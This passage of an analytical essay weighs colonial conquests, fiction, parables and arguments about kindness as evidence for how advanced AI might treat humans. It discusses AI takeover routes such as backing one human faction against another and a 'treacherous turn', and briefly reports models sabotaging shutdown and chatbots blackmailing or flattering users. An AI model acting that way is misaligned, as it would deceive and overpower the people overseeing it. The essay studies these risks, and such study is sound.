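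In *Stranger danger* (2017), Hickman and Boatright defend the analogies against Denning, arguing that encounters on Earth are the only empirical information available. They point out that native populations in the Americas fell by up to 90%. They reject her suggestion that people may come to see these encounters less negatively because they produced valuable hybrid societies, replying that some of the peoples concerned no longer exist to dispute it. They wrongly count the Tasmanians among those peoples, since Aboriginal Tasmanian communities exist today.

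Hickman and Boatright sort encounters by whether the two populations were related and whether they had human-level intelligence. Europeans and Native Americans belong to one species, while modern humans and Neanderthals belong to two closely related ones. For unrelated populations that both have human-level intelligence, they write "no data". Aliens and a capable AI would both belong in this category.

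Every encounter in their table ended badly for one side, and they conclude that policymakers should not ignore this. But the table lists only tragic encounters, so it can't show how often encounters end in tragedy. It would have left out the wolves that walk peacefully among gelada monkeys, for example. As with the Moche pots, a lack of other evidence may justify using an analogy, but it doesn't make the analogy strong.

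### How small forces took over large societies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), then at AI Impacts, argues that a single party could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined, though some people assume otherwise. His evidence is that small groups of Europeans with fairly modest advantages took over much larger societies. He says he is not a historian and presents his accounts as summaries of Wikipedia.

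Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés gained an audience with the emperor, took him hostage and ruled the city through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition, he marched back to the coast, defeated it and added the survivors to his army.

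The people of Tenochtitlan drove Cortés out in 1520 with heavy losses. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, where people were already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, and organised a general uprising while smallpox spread through the country. At the final assault in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

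Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the Inca emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him at their meeting and took him hostage. Pizarro later murdered the emperor and ruled through his successors. Spain took another 40 years to gain full control.

Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about 1,000 European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from richer and more populous states, some of which had more cannons than he did.

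Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. He suspects that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, and his "non-expert guess" is that this came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for more than a century, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never met an enemy of this kind.

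The main criticism, made by Matthew Barnett and others, is that epidemics were mostly responsible for the conquests in the Americas. When Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan, smallpox had killed many of the Aztec army's commanders and weakened other soldiers. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew the limit in a note, saying that he had read "three giant history books" and that his original claims were correct, but he didn't say what in the books persuaded him. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he again says that his overall opinion hasn't changed.

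Smallpox killed Cortés's local allies as well as his enemies, so it can't by itself explain why his side won. Few adult Spaniards caught it, though, which helped them dominate their own coalition. Afonso is better evidence for Kokotajlo's argument because he succeeded without a plague or a civil war. But he wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he had better ships and more support from home.

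Many historians would also question whether a small force conquered Mexico. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés's local allies outnumbered his Spaniards by at least 80 to one at the end. It may be more accurate to say that a coalition of mostly Mexican peoples overthrew the Aztecs, and that its smallest member, the Spanish, then took control of it. Spanish control was also incomplete for a long time, since Indigenous nobles went on governing many towns. Most people still felt its effects, because the conquerors suppressed their religion, destroyed their temples and forced many of them to work.

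Kokotajlo anticipates the charge that he picked unusual successes. He replies that three such conquerors from one small region and period are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that he predicted a third example before he had heard of Afonso. The prediction is a fair check, but a search for successes misses the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander who failed to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile held off Spain for centuries. These failures make Kokotajlo's cases a poor guide to how often a takeover attempt would succeed, though they don't refute his claim, which is only that such conquests are "occasionally possible".

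### Mexico, Tasmania and New Zealand

Conquered peoples were treated differently in different places. In Mexico, the Spaniards wanted labour, tribute and converts to Christianity, and were too few to do the work themselves, so they had reason to keep the population alive. They still overworked people, and epidemics killed most of the population over the following century. As with livestock, being useful to the stronger party did not bring good treatment.

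The British who settled Tasmania in 1803 wanted grassland for sheep. Convicts did most of the work, so the colonists had little need for the labour of the several thousand people already living there. Within about 30 years, violence and disease had killed most of these people, and the colonial government had moved most of the survivors to an island, where many more died. H. G. Wells had this history in mind when he invented his Martian invaders. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today are descended from women who lived with seal hunters on the islands to the north.

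New Zealand became part of the same empire, and settlers there wanted land too. But the Māori had muskets and strong fortifications, and in 1840 they greatly outnumbered the settlers. That year the Crown and many chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In the English text the chiefs gave up sovereignty, while in the Māori text they gave up something closer to a right to govern and kept their authority over their lands. Once there were about as many settlers as Māori, the government went to war with some tribes and confiscated large areas of land. But the treaty never lost all its force. Since 1975 a tribunal has heard claims about breaches of it, and governments have apologised, paid compensation and returned some land.

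| | Mexico | Tasmania | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Steel, horses and guns helped the Spaniards | Colonists had guns and soon had far greater numbers | Both sides had guns |
| Disease | Smallpox struck during the war, and later epidemics killed most people | Killed many, especially in exile | Killed many Māori in the 19th century |
| Local allies | Supplied most of Cortés's army | Played a small part | Some Māori fought on the government's side |
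| What the newcomers wanted | Labour, tribute and converts | Grazing land | Trade at first, then land |
| Dissent among the newcomers | Las Casas and other friars won legal reforms | London warned the colony too late | Missionaries and officials wanted a treaty |

These cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Tasmania and New Zealand are the closest pair, because the government and the demand for land were similar in both. The comparison suggests that the Māori got a treaty partly because they could fight, and that the treaty protected them less as the balance of power changed. But British opinion had also changed by the time of the treaty in 1840. Parliament had abolished slavery in most of the empire a few years earlier, and humanitarian campaigners had more influence.

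Dissent among the colonisers had limited effects. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Spanish friar who had once lived off forced Indigenous labour, spent decades campaigning against it. In 1542 the Spanish king issued laws that banned the enslavement of Indigenous people and would have gradually ended the grants of labour that colonists depended on. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the king's viceroy, and the king repealed the provision ending the grants. Las Casas's sympathy was also uneven, since he had earlier proposed bringing in African slaves to spare Indigenous workers, which he later regretted. In 1830 a British minister warned Tasmania's governor that the extinction of the Aboriginal people would leave an "indelible stain" on the British government, but most Aboriginal Tasmanians had already died.

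### Which lessons carry over to AI?

Kokotajlo's lessons about power assume little about what an AI would want. Whatever its final goal, an AI that needed resources could gain by supporting one human faction against another, as Cortés did with the Tlaxcalans. Kokotajlo suggests that the contest might look like one group of people against another, rather than humans against robots. A group with AI advisers might win, and the advisers might gradually become the real rulers. He adds that the conquerors succeeded even while fighting one another, so rivalry between AIs would not necessarily protect people.

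Pizarro's promise of peace resembles what writers on AI call a *treacherous turn*, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win. Other European powers went on making treaties with Spain after it betrayed its Mexican allies, probably because they did not see those allies as part of their own group. This may weaken the argument that an AI would keep its agreements with humans to preserve its reputation with other AIs.

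These lessons apply only to an AI that can pursue a plan over months or years and has goals that power would help it achieve. The conquerors also had experience, but no AI would have experience of taking over the world. Kokotajlo supposes that greater intelligence could make up for this, which is plausible, though the history can't confirm it. Like the gorillas and unlike AI companies, the Aztecs could not design the stronger party or study it in advance. But they did not depend on the Spaniards to run their economy, whereas people may come to depend on AI in that way before they discover its aims.

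The lessons about treatment carry over less well to AI. Greed for gold and land explains much of what the colonisers did, and fear and revenge also drove the violence in Tasmania. An AI might have none of these motives. Much of the 90% fall in population came from diseases that neither side understood, such as smallpox, which an AI wouldn't carry. The death toll therefore doesn't measure how cruelly the conquerors chose to act, although war, hunger and forced labour made the epidemics worse.

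The sources of restraint were human too. Las Casas could argue that Indigenous people had souls and were the king's subjects, and his opponents had to reply within the same religion and law. Conquerors also had children with the people they conquered. People arguing for restraint would have less to appeal to in an AI with no religion, relatives or legal obligations, so optimists who cite the reforms of 1542 or the Treaty of Waitangi have to explain what would restrain an AI instead.

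Of these conquests, the colonisation of Tasmania probably needs the fewest assumptions to serve as a model for AI. The colonists wanted the land that Aboriginal Tasmanians lived on and didn't need the people themselves, which is also why habitat loss needs the fewest assumptions among the animal cases.

### Indigenous proposals for relations with AI

Indigenous scholars have also used this history to ask what the stronger or more active party owes the other. The archaeologist Sonya Atalay and colleagues ask astronomers to state that all life has a right to refuse contact, and that whoever seeks contact is responsible for protecting those they reach. Atalay warns that good intentions can still lead to disaster. James Cook's crew went to the Pacific partly to observe Venus crossing the Sun, then landed in New Zealand and Australia. Lempert describes those landings as the start of centuries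 of violent dispossession. If the same principle applied to AI, companies would need to show more than good intentions before building, without asking everyone else, something that could change everyone's life.

In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) make the most developed proposal about AI itself. They suggest bringing AI into the "circle of relationships" that many Indigenous traditions extend to animals, plants, rocks and rivers, rather than treating it as a tool or a slave. They draw on the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who describes two attitudes behind respect for other forms of life: disciplining oneself to act responsibly towards them, and trying to make agreements with them on terms both sides accept.

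The four authors say that they don't speak for their communities. Three of them write separate sections, which draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota traditions. The Hawaiian section uses *pono*, roughly correctness and balance, as the standard for relationships. It argues that using AI as a slave upsets this balance among humans as well, because it adds only to the power and wealth of AI's developers. The Lakota section argues that people can't form a relationship with anything non-human until they accept that it is a being.

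Archer Pechawis, who writes as a Plains Cree person, reports that when he raised the idea of accepting AI as kin at a dinner with mostly Native friends, most of them opposed it, some vehemently. One later explained that companies had already developed AI as an exploitative technology. Keith Goulet, a Cree language expert, was more open and immediately worked out which kinship terms would suit a younger or an older AI. But he would accept an AI as kin only "with a proviso", and pointed out that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

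Pechawis also forecasts from colonial history, but his forecast differs from Hawking's and Kokotajlo's. He fears very powerful systems that work for governments and corporations and follow the same values that led to the genocide of Indigenous peoples, rather than a rogue AI that sets out to destroy humanity. An AI wouldn't need to develop a conqueror's motives by itself, because the institutions that own it would supply them. His prediction therefore avoids the main weakness in comparing AI with Columbus, though it applies only while those institutions remain in control.

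His remedies include programming languages based on Cree and other Indigenous ways of thinking. He admits that even in the best case these would shape only a tiny fraction of the world's AI, since Indigenous people make up about 5% of Canada's population and 2% of the United States'. He also suggests that Indigenous communities could teach their languages to a self-aware AI and welcome it into their cultural life.

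Kinship in these traditions involves obligations on both sides, but Lewis and colleagues mostly discuss how humans should behave. Robin Hanson, who compares fear of AI with slaveholders' fear of freed slaves, would probably share their dislike of treating AI as a slave. But treating an AI well would make people safer only if the AI could return the respect or had learned to. An AI indifferent to humans might accept the invitation and learn the language without taking on the obligations.

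## Can fiction about advanced civilisations count as evidence?

The colonisation of Tasmania, which inspired H. G. Wells's Martian invaders, is evidence of how a stronger group once treated a weaker one. Wells could have made the Martians behave in any way he liked, so they are evidence only of what he thought or found exciting. People still bring up such stories when they talk about AI. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that more than half the time he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

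Generalising from fictional evidence means drawing conclusions about the world from events an author invented. Yudkowsky named this mistake in a 2003 talk and explains it in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Hardly anyone who mentions *The Matrix* thinks it is true, so he has to explain how people who know the film is fiction can still reason badly from it.

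### How a story comes to act like a memory

Yudkowsky argues that a forecaster who doesn't know which of three things will happen can give each a probability, but a novelist has to pick one. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero, boarding an alien ship, carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody would read a whole novel like that, so writers choose definite details, and they choose them to suit the story. Readers then refer to the result by a short name such as "The Matrix", which makes dozens of separate guesses look like a single idea.

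Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He calls the *Matrix* scenario a 100-bit proposition, so the odds against it start at a 31-digit number to one. Evidence worth 98 bits would bring them to four to one against, and eight more bits would make them 64 to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the scenario worth considering. A film supplies none of that evidence, so someone who starts by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped this step.

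The figures are only illustrative, since nobody can count the bits of information in a film. They apply much more to detailed scenarios than to vague ones. The prediction that AI will be indifferent to people leaves almost every detail open, so it needs far less evidence than the prediction that machines will keep people in capsules.

Starting from a film also determines what people talk about. People who start from *The Matrix* picture robot armies and a long war, so they discuss who would win. They overlook the many different kinds of mind an AI could have, and whether the outcome depends on what its makers do at the start. Arguing that the film is wrong doesn't help much, because it keeps the discussion on the film's scenario.

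Yudkowsky thinks that people end up treating a story such as *The Terminator* as a historical case. When he asks people to suppose that someone builds a very smart AI, they reply, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" in the tone they might use about a war that happened on another planet. Viewers hadn't taken the films as prophecy, since they didn't hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, when the machines start a nuclear war in the story.

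Yudkowsky once treated fiction as evidence himself. Someone cited a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that connecting brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that neither the character nor the hardware existed. He could properly say only that the novelist had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might have had nothing to do with Vinge's own forecast.

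An author's choice can count as a kind of testimony, which carries more weight if the author knows the subject and the plot didn't force the choice. Vinge was a computer scientist, so his opinion was worth having, but his essays about superhuman intelligence are a better source for his forecast than his fiction because he didn't have to fit them to a plot.

### Good stories and likely ones

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom describes a related problem, *good-story bias*. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the chance of events that make good stories, because those events feel familiar. Bostrom asks when his readers last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation replacing it. He thinks this may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off robot warriors,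 though it would be less entertaining to watch.

He recommends shifting some belief from exciting scenarios to boring ones. He adds that this might raise the overall probability we assign to existential risks, which threaten to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The bias alone doesn't establish that, because the scenarios that would make dull films include both sudden extinction and a century in which AI systems do people's accounts, break down occasionally and get better safety rules each time. Someone who corrects for the bias should consider a robot war less likely, but still has to find out which of the dull outcomes is more likely.

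Good-story bias also makes pleasant futures easy to overlook, because a plot needs trouble. Iain M. Banks invented the Culture, a society in which almost everyone is safe and content, but he set most of his novels about it at its edges, among spies, mercenaries and wars.

Definite details make a story less probable even when each of them is likely. Suppose a screenwriter imagines the following:

1. An AI becomes far more capable than people.
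2. It decides to get rid of them.
3. It attacks with robots.
4. Enough people survive to organise a resistance.
5. The resistance wins by destroying a central computer.

Suppose each of the five steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, which is generous. The probability of the whole story is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it would be about 11%. Yet every detail makes the film more vivid, and psychologists have found that people sometimes judge a detailed scenario more probable than a more general one that includes it.

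Sceptics can misuse the same calculation. The 33% is the probability of that one story, and it leaves out every case in which the AI uses a disease instead of robots, or in which people lose. Multiplying the five numbers shows only that one route is less likely than it looked. To estimate the chance that humans lose control to an AI, sceptics would also have to add the probabilities of the other routes.

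### What four authors assumed

Wells, Arthur C. Clarke, Banks and Liu Cixin all wrote about humans who meet a far stronger party. If their stories were forecasts, they would contradict each other, mainly because each author gave the stronger party a different motive.

In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), the Martians need a warmer planet because Mars is cooling, and they live on blood they take from people. Wells's Martians have no sympathy for their victims. His narrator speculates that they may have descended from beings like us whose brains grew as their bodies dwindled, and that without a body the brain would become "a mere selfish intelligence". But if sympathy comes with having a body, selfishness probably does too.

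*The War of the Worlds* also draws on how humans treat animals. A soldier in the novel predicts that the Martians will keep some people as pets and teach them tricks, more than a century before Wozniak and Musk compared humans living with AI to pet dogs. Of the Martians' motives, only their need for Earth's resources could plausibly apply to an AI, which wouldn't want human blood.

The stronger party in Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) is much kinder. The Overlords station their ships above the world's great cities and end war. They stop a bullfight by making the spectators feel the bull's pain. But they work for a collective being, the Overmind, and have come to watch over humanity while human children change into something that can join the Overmind. The children leave, ordinary humanity dies out, and Earth is destroyed.

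In *Childhood's End*, Clarke assumes that a stronger party can treat individuals well for decades while pursuing an end they would never have chosen. This is a useful caution against taking good treatment as proof of good intentions. But the example depends on a hidden plan, which Clarke included because he was writing a mystery. An AI that behaved well for decades might or might not have such a plan.

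In Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, immensely intelligent machines called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds on which people live. The Culture has no money and very little law. Energy and materials are so plentiful that looking after people takes almost none of a Mind's resources. But a Mind that can easily look after people still needs a reason to do so, just as Bernard Arnault would need a reason to give someone $77.

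In Banks's novels, the Minds' kindness depends on how people first made them and on pressure from their equals. In *Look to Windward* (2000), AIs built without any cultural bias soon abandon the physical universe, so the Minds that stay are the ones that inherited something from their makers. In *Excession* (1996), the other Minds shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission. The novels therefore give little support to Wozniak's view that intelligence brings respect by itself. They also include people who are not grateful, such as the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, who fights against the Culture because machines run it.

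Liu's *The Dark Forest* (2008) differs from the other three because a character states the reasoning as an argument. Every civilisation's first need is to survive. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Two civilisations in different star systems can't be sure of each other's intentions, and a weak one may suddenly leap ahead in technology. The safest policy is therefore to keep quiet and destroy any civilisation that reveals its position, like a hunter in a dark forest.

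Liu's argument applies only partly to humans and AI. Hiding is irrelevant because people and AI systems already know where to find each other. They can also exchange messages in seconds instead of decades, and researchers can examine an AI's workings to some extent. These give them ways to reduce mistrust that Liu's civilisations lack. The premise that a weaker civilisation could suddenly leap ahead applies better, since humans might build a rival superintelligence, as Soares warns. However, that would matter less to an AI that was already far ahead.

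Counting stories cannot settle how advanced AI would treat humans. If more films feature hostile machines than friendly ones, that shows what studios expect audiences to pay for.

### Do readers absorb what stories tell them?

Yudkowsky relies mostly on his own conversations to support his claim that a film can act like a memory. Psychologists have tested a similar claim since the early 1990s.

Gerrig and Prentice (1991), in *The Representation of Fictional Information*, gave people short stories containing invented facts. In stories of this kind, characters talk about the real world and say some things that are plainly false, such as that most forms of mental illness are contagious. Readers later took longer than expected to reject such statements. A second experiment showed that they also kept the fictional information partly separate from their other knowledge. Gerrig and Prentice concluded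 that readers form "hybrid representations", which are only partly absorbed into general knowledge.

Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis tested whether readers are less easily persuaded by a story when they know its setting. In *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts* (1997), students read a story set at either their own university or another one. The story contained weak, unsupported assertions, and it changed the students' beliefs only when it was set at the other university. The researchers inferred that readers accept a story's claims unless they make an effort to disbelieve them, and that a familiar setting prompts that effort.

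If that were right, stories about superintelligence should be especially persuasive, because nobody is familiar with the setting. But in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, Wheeler, Green and Brock repeated the experiment three times at Ohio State University, and the difference between home and away settings did not reliably reappear, though the stories again changed students' beliefs.

Other experiments measure whether people repeat a story's mistakes as facts. A character might say he hopes to cross the Atlantic, "the world's largest ocean". Readers later take a general knowledge test, with instructions to leave a question blank rather than guess. The table gives the results for 72 students who read two stories each.

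| What the story stated | Correct answers | Answers with the story's error |
|---|---|---|
| The true fact | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| Neither the fact nor the error | 30.6% | 4.6% |
| The error | 21.2% | 36.5% |

Reading the error made students about eight times as likely to give that wrong answer. In the same experiment, some stories had a narrator who admitted to being forgetful and irresponsible. Students still repeated 32.3% of this narrator's errors, compared with 40.6% of a dependable narrator's.

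Knowing the correct answer only partly protects readers from picking up errors in fiction. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked people general knowledge questions two weeks before giving them stories with errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". Some participants who had first answered correctly gave the story's wrong answer when they were asked again after reading.

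Warnings don't seem to work either. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio describe three attempts to protect readers from errors in stories. Telling students in advance that the stories contained errors made no difference, and neither did simplifying the stories to free up their attention. Students did better when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error, but they still learned some of the errors. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) found that highlighting the phrases that needed checking made readers more likely to repeat the errors. Dreyer (2013), reviewing Marsh and Fazio's work for a blog on the psychology of fiction, concludes that people stop thinking critically while they read stories.

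That claim is probably too strong. According to *Memory of Fictional Information*, keeping fact and fiction apart is a basic human ability that supports children's pretend play from about 12 months. Most students in the table didn't repeat the error, and many left the question blank. But labelling a story as fiction may matter less than one would hope. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) told some of their 1,742 participants that a short story was based on true events and others that it was fictional, and found no difference in how people read it.

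In 2014 David Rapp and colleagues put true and false facts into fantasy and science fiction stories and found that readers relied on the false ones less than when the setting was realistic. The research may therefore apply less well to films like *The Terminator*. The experiments also concern isolated facts, such as the name of an ocean, on which most people have no strong opinion. They make it likely that people treat some of what they read in fiction as knowledge, but they don't measure how far a film about machines shapes a forecast about AI.

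A survey experiment published in 2018 by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter comes closer to that question. They found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This could be because of the films, or because people who choose to watch them differ in other ways. Reminding keen viewers of the films before asking for their views strengthened the effect, which is better evidence that the films had some influence. Even so, opposing a weapon isn't a factual mistake, and someone may have good reasons for a view that a film first brought to mind.

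### What stories are good for

Fiction can still show that an outcome is conceivable, which is enough to answer someone who says it isn't. Banks's Minds are a fair reply to someone who insists that a being far more intelligent than humans could only enslave or ignore them. They do not show that anybody could build such a machine, just as being able to follow a story about time travel is not evidence that time travel is possible.

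Stories can also expose assumptions that people didn't know they were making. The anteater farms in Conitzer's memoirs of humans aligned with ants show how an AI that wanted only to help could still fail to do what its owners had wanted, which some readers may have assumed was impossible. The humans in the memoirs needn't exist for the story to show this, just as a thought experiment in physics needn't be carried out in a laboratory.

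Some philosophers go further and treat writing speculative fiction as a form of argument. They argue that it has an advantage over an ordinary philosophical paper because the writer doesn't have to justify the starting points. This freedom helps someone exploring what would follow if Minds existed. But for a forecaster, the main difficulty is judging whether the starting points will come true, and a story can make them seem settled by beginning after they have.

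It is also a mistake to dismiss a danger because it resembles a film. Wells complained in the 1890s that if a writer put human extinction into a tale, every reviewer in London would call the theme "utterly impossible". Films such as *The Terminator* are not evidence for or against the claim that machines will attack people. They could influence how AI behaves through the text that developers train it on, but they would then be a cause of that behaviour rather than evidence about it.

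### The sparrows and the owl

Writers on AI risk often argue in parables. *Parables & Fables*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists several by well-known contributors, including Yudkowsky, and links to Bostrom's fable about a tyrannical dragon. Bostrom also opened *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on AI risk, with a fable about sparrows.

In Bostrom's fable, a sparrow tired of building nests suggests that the flock get an owl to help with the work, look after the old and the young, and keep watch for the cat. The flock sets off to find an owl chick or an egg. A one-eyed sparrow named Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl, but the others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough and taming can wait. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on the problem and soon discover how difficult it is without an owl to practise on, and Bostrom doesn't reveal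 how the story ends.

The fable works as an argument about the order in which to do things, and that argument doesn't depend on evidence about real sparrows and owls. If you are about to acquire something that you won't be able to control by force, you should know how to control it before it arrives.

But owls eat small birds, so every reader expects the worst before Scronkfinkle speaks, and the argument hasn't justified that expectation. An AI hasn't inherited an instinct to prey on people, and its makers have some influence over what it wants, whereas sparrows can't redesign an owl. The two or three sparrows at home also have no owl to practise on, while AI researchers have had many generations of weaker systems to experiment with. One of the main disputes about AI risk is whether what researchers learn from those systems will still hold for a much stronger one.

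### Mink, Sable and the dragons

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables much more heavily in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The founders of the AI company Mechanize attacked the book for this that November in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They wrote that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and that one of the book's three parts is entirely a story about an AI called Sable. The chapter with the main argument for expecting misaligned AI contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens observing Earth, and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink. Barnett and colleagues found effectively no empirical research in that chapter to support its central claim that current training methods produce minds with alien motives.

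It is an odd position for Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. He would presumably reply that he and Soares use Sable to illustrate an argument they make elsewhere. He has long maintained that it is easier to predict where a process will end than which path it will take, and the exact path of Sable's takeover could be wrong without affecting his conclusion. That distinction is reasonable, but Sable's story fills a third of the book, so readers spend hours on one vivid case, and Marsh and Fazio's results suggest that warning them it is fictional wouldn't undo all of its effects.

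Barnett and colleagues' deeper complaint is that the theory behind the parables can't be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have strange goals that they might pursue only once they are powerful, and they regard friendly behaviour in today's chatbots as weak evidence because developers trained them to seem friendly. The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but unreasonable to believe without specific evidence.

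The cookie example is persuasive because readers know a lot about colleagues. Many thousands of people have brought baking to work, and hardly any of it was poisoned. No such record exists for systems that could overpower their makers. The record for existing AI is mixed. The critics point out that most conversations with chatbots are harmless, but in Palisade's tests some models sabotaged their own shutdown.

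A parable is easier to judge if we ask whether its mechanism also applies to AI. The book compares training an AI to natural selection, which favoured humans who had many surviving children but produced a species that loves ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can act only on genes, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think human learning is a closer match, and that what people learn is fairly predictable. For example, children who grow up where everyone condemns lending at interest usually come to condemn it too.

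A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay disputed this. The commenter argued that developers do adjust every connection, but with a simple rule that would easily fit into DNA, and that being able to reach every part of a network doesn't mean understanding what to change. Neither side's argument depends on the two aliens, because the disagreement is about how training works, which researchers can study.

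The same commenter objected to the demand for precedents. There may be good reasons to expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems, and if so, its absence today proves little. "Logical chains and structural arguments are still valid epistemic tools", the commenter wrote, adding that when experiments do show bad behaviour, people dismiss them as artificial. Other defenders of the book say that the problem of untestability applies to both sides. If two theories make the same predictions about today's AI and differ only about superintelligence, evidence from today's AI can't favour either one.

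The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Barnett and colleagues say they are asking only for a theory with some evidence behind it, not for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence. A valid argument still needs true premises. Engineers can calculate that a new bridge will collapse before anyone has built it, but they rely on measurements of steel. Yudkowsky and Soares need comparable evidence, and they offer some in an online appendix that lists cases of chatbots that blackmailed, cheated or flattered users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these vices look human rather than alien.

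Yudkowsky and Soares use a parable to answer the suggestion that AI might improve slowly enough for people to correct it. In the parable, people try to enslave unfriendly dragons. However slowly the dragons grow up, in the end "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether it matters how slowly they grow up. They add that AI models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released models, found problems and fixed them.

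The first reply misses the story's point that gradual growth is no protection if the only test that matters comes when the dragons are strong enough to win. The second reply is better because it challenges Yudkowsky and Soares's assumptions that the dragons are unfriendly from the start and that nothing their keepers do while they are small will change that. If young dragons showed their real intentions and responded to training, slow growth would help a great deal. With AI, much therefore depends on how well a system's behaviour while it is weak predicts its behaviour once it could get its way by force.

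## Does human kindness to weaker creatures make kindness in AI likely?

Soares describes an AI that burns the forests and encloses the Sun, and he assumes that it gives human welfare no weight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, challenged that assumption in 2023 in an exchange of comments with Soares on LessWrong. He thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But he doubts that anyone can be nearly certain an AI would be totally indifferent to humans, because humans, the only highly intelligent species we have observed, aren't totally indifferent to weaker creatures.

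Christiano uses *kindness* in a narrow sense. An agent is kind if it spends some share of its resources, however small, on what existing weak agents want. A weak agent is a being with preferences but no power to make a stronger party respect them. Caring about what actual cows want counts as kindness, but liking the look of cows in a field doesn't, because someone with that taste might be happier with better-looking artificial cows. Soares calls kindness in this sense *pseudokindness* because he thinks the ordinary word suggests too much.

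### A millionth or a trillionth

Christiano estimates that humans collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to what weak agents want. He understands Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. If so, they expect AI to be at least a million times less kind than humans, and he finds it strange to be confident of that.

Christiano's figure for humans is plausible. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is a little over $100 million. Americans alone spend about a thousand times that on their pets. Much of this spending is for the owners, but if a few thousandths of it went on what the animals themselves want, that amount would pass his threshold.

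Christiano accepts that people kill cows when it helps them achieve something else, and claims only that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Humans can meet that standard and still slaughter 88 billion land animals a year. Kindness at this level therefore protects weak creatures only when sparing them requires giving up almost nothing.

A tiny share of an AI's resources might still be enough for humans, because a superintelligence could have so much. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nearly 20 times the power that humanity uses now. Leaving Earth all its sunlight would take about 450 trillionths. An AI that had enclosed the Sun and set aside a millionth of its output for weak agents could do this and still have more than 99.9% of that millionth left.

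Christiano also argues that evolution or training would select only weakly against such a small preference, since it hardly affects how well an agent competes. Whether a mind has it would then depend on accidental details of how that mind formed. A mind with many unrelated preferences has more chances to include a kind one. For example, if an AI had 1,000 independent preferences and each had a 0.1% chance of being kind, the chance of at least one kind preference would be about 63%. But if kindness required some feature of the whole mind, such as a human-like way of imagining other people's pain, the preferences wouldn't be independent, and having 1,000 of them might not raise the chance at all.

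### How humans came to care about other species

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human kindness depended on a series of accidents. They start with the fact that people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe, and suggest the following explanation:

1. Our ancestors lived in groups and needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them.
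2. Brains are hard to predict, but each of these ancestors had a brain much like everyone else's. Evolution could therefore use an individual's own brain as a model of other people's.
3. The brain doesn't fully separate these imagined feelings from its own, so imagining someone else's pain hurts a little.

They add that friendship, romantic love and family love merged into general goodwill because our ancestors weren't yet clever enough to work out explicitly whom they would benefit from helping. They admit that the real history was probably more complicated and may go back long before primates.

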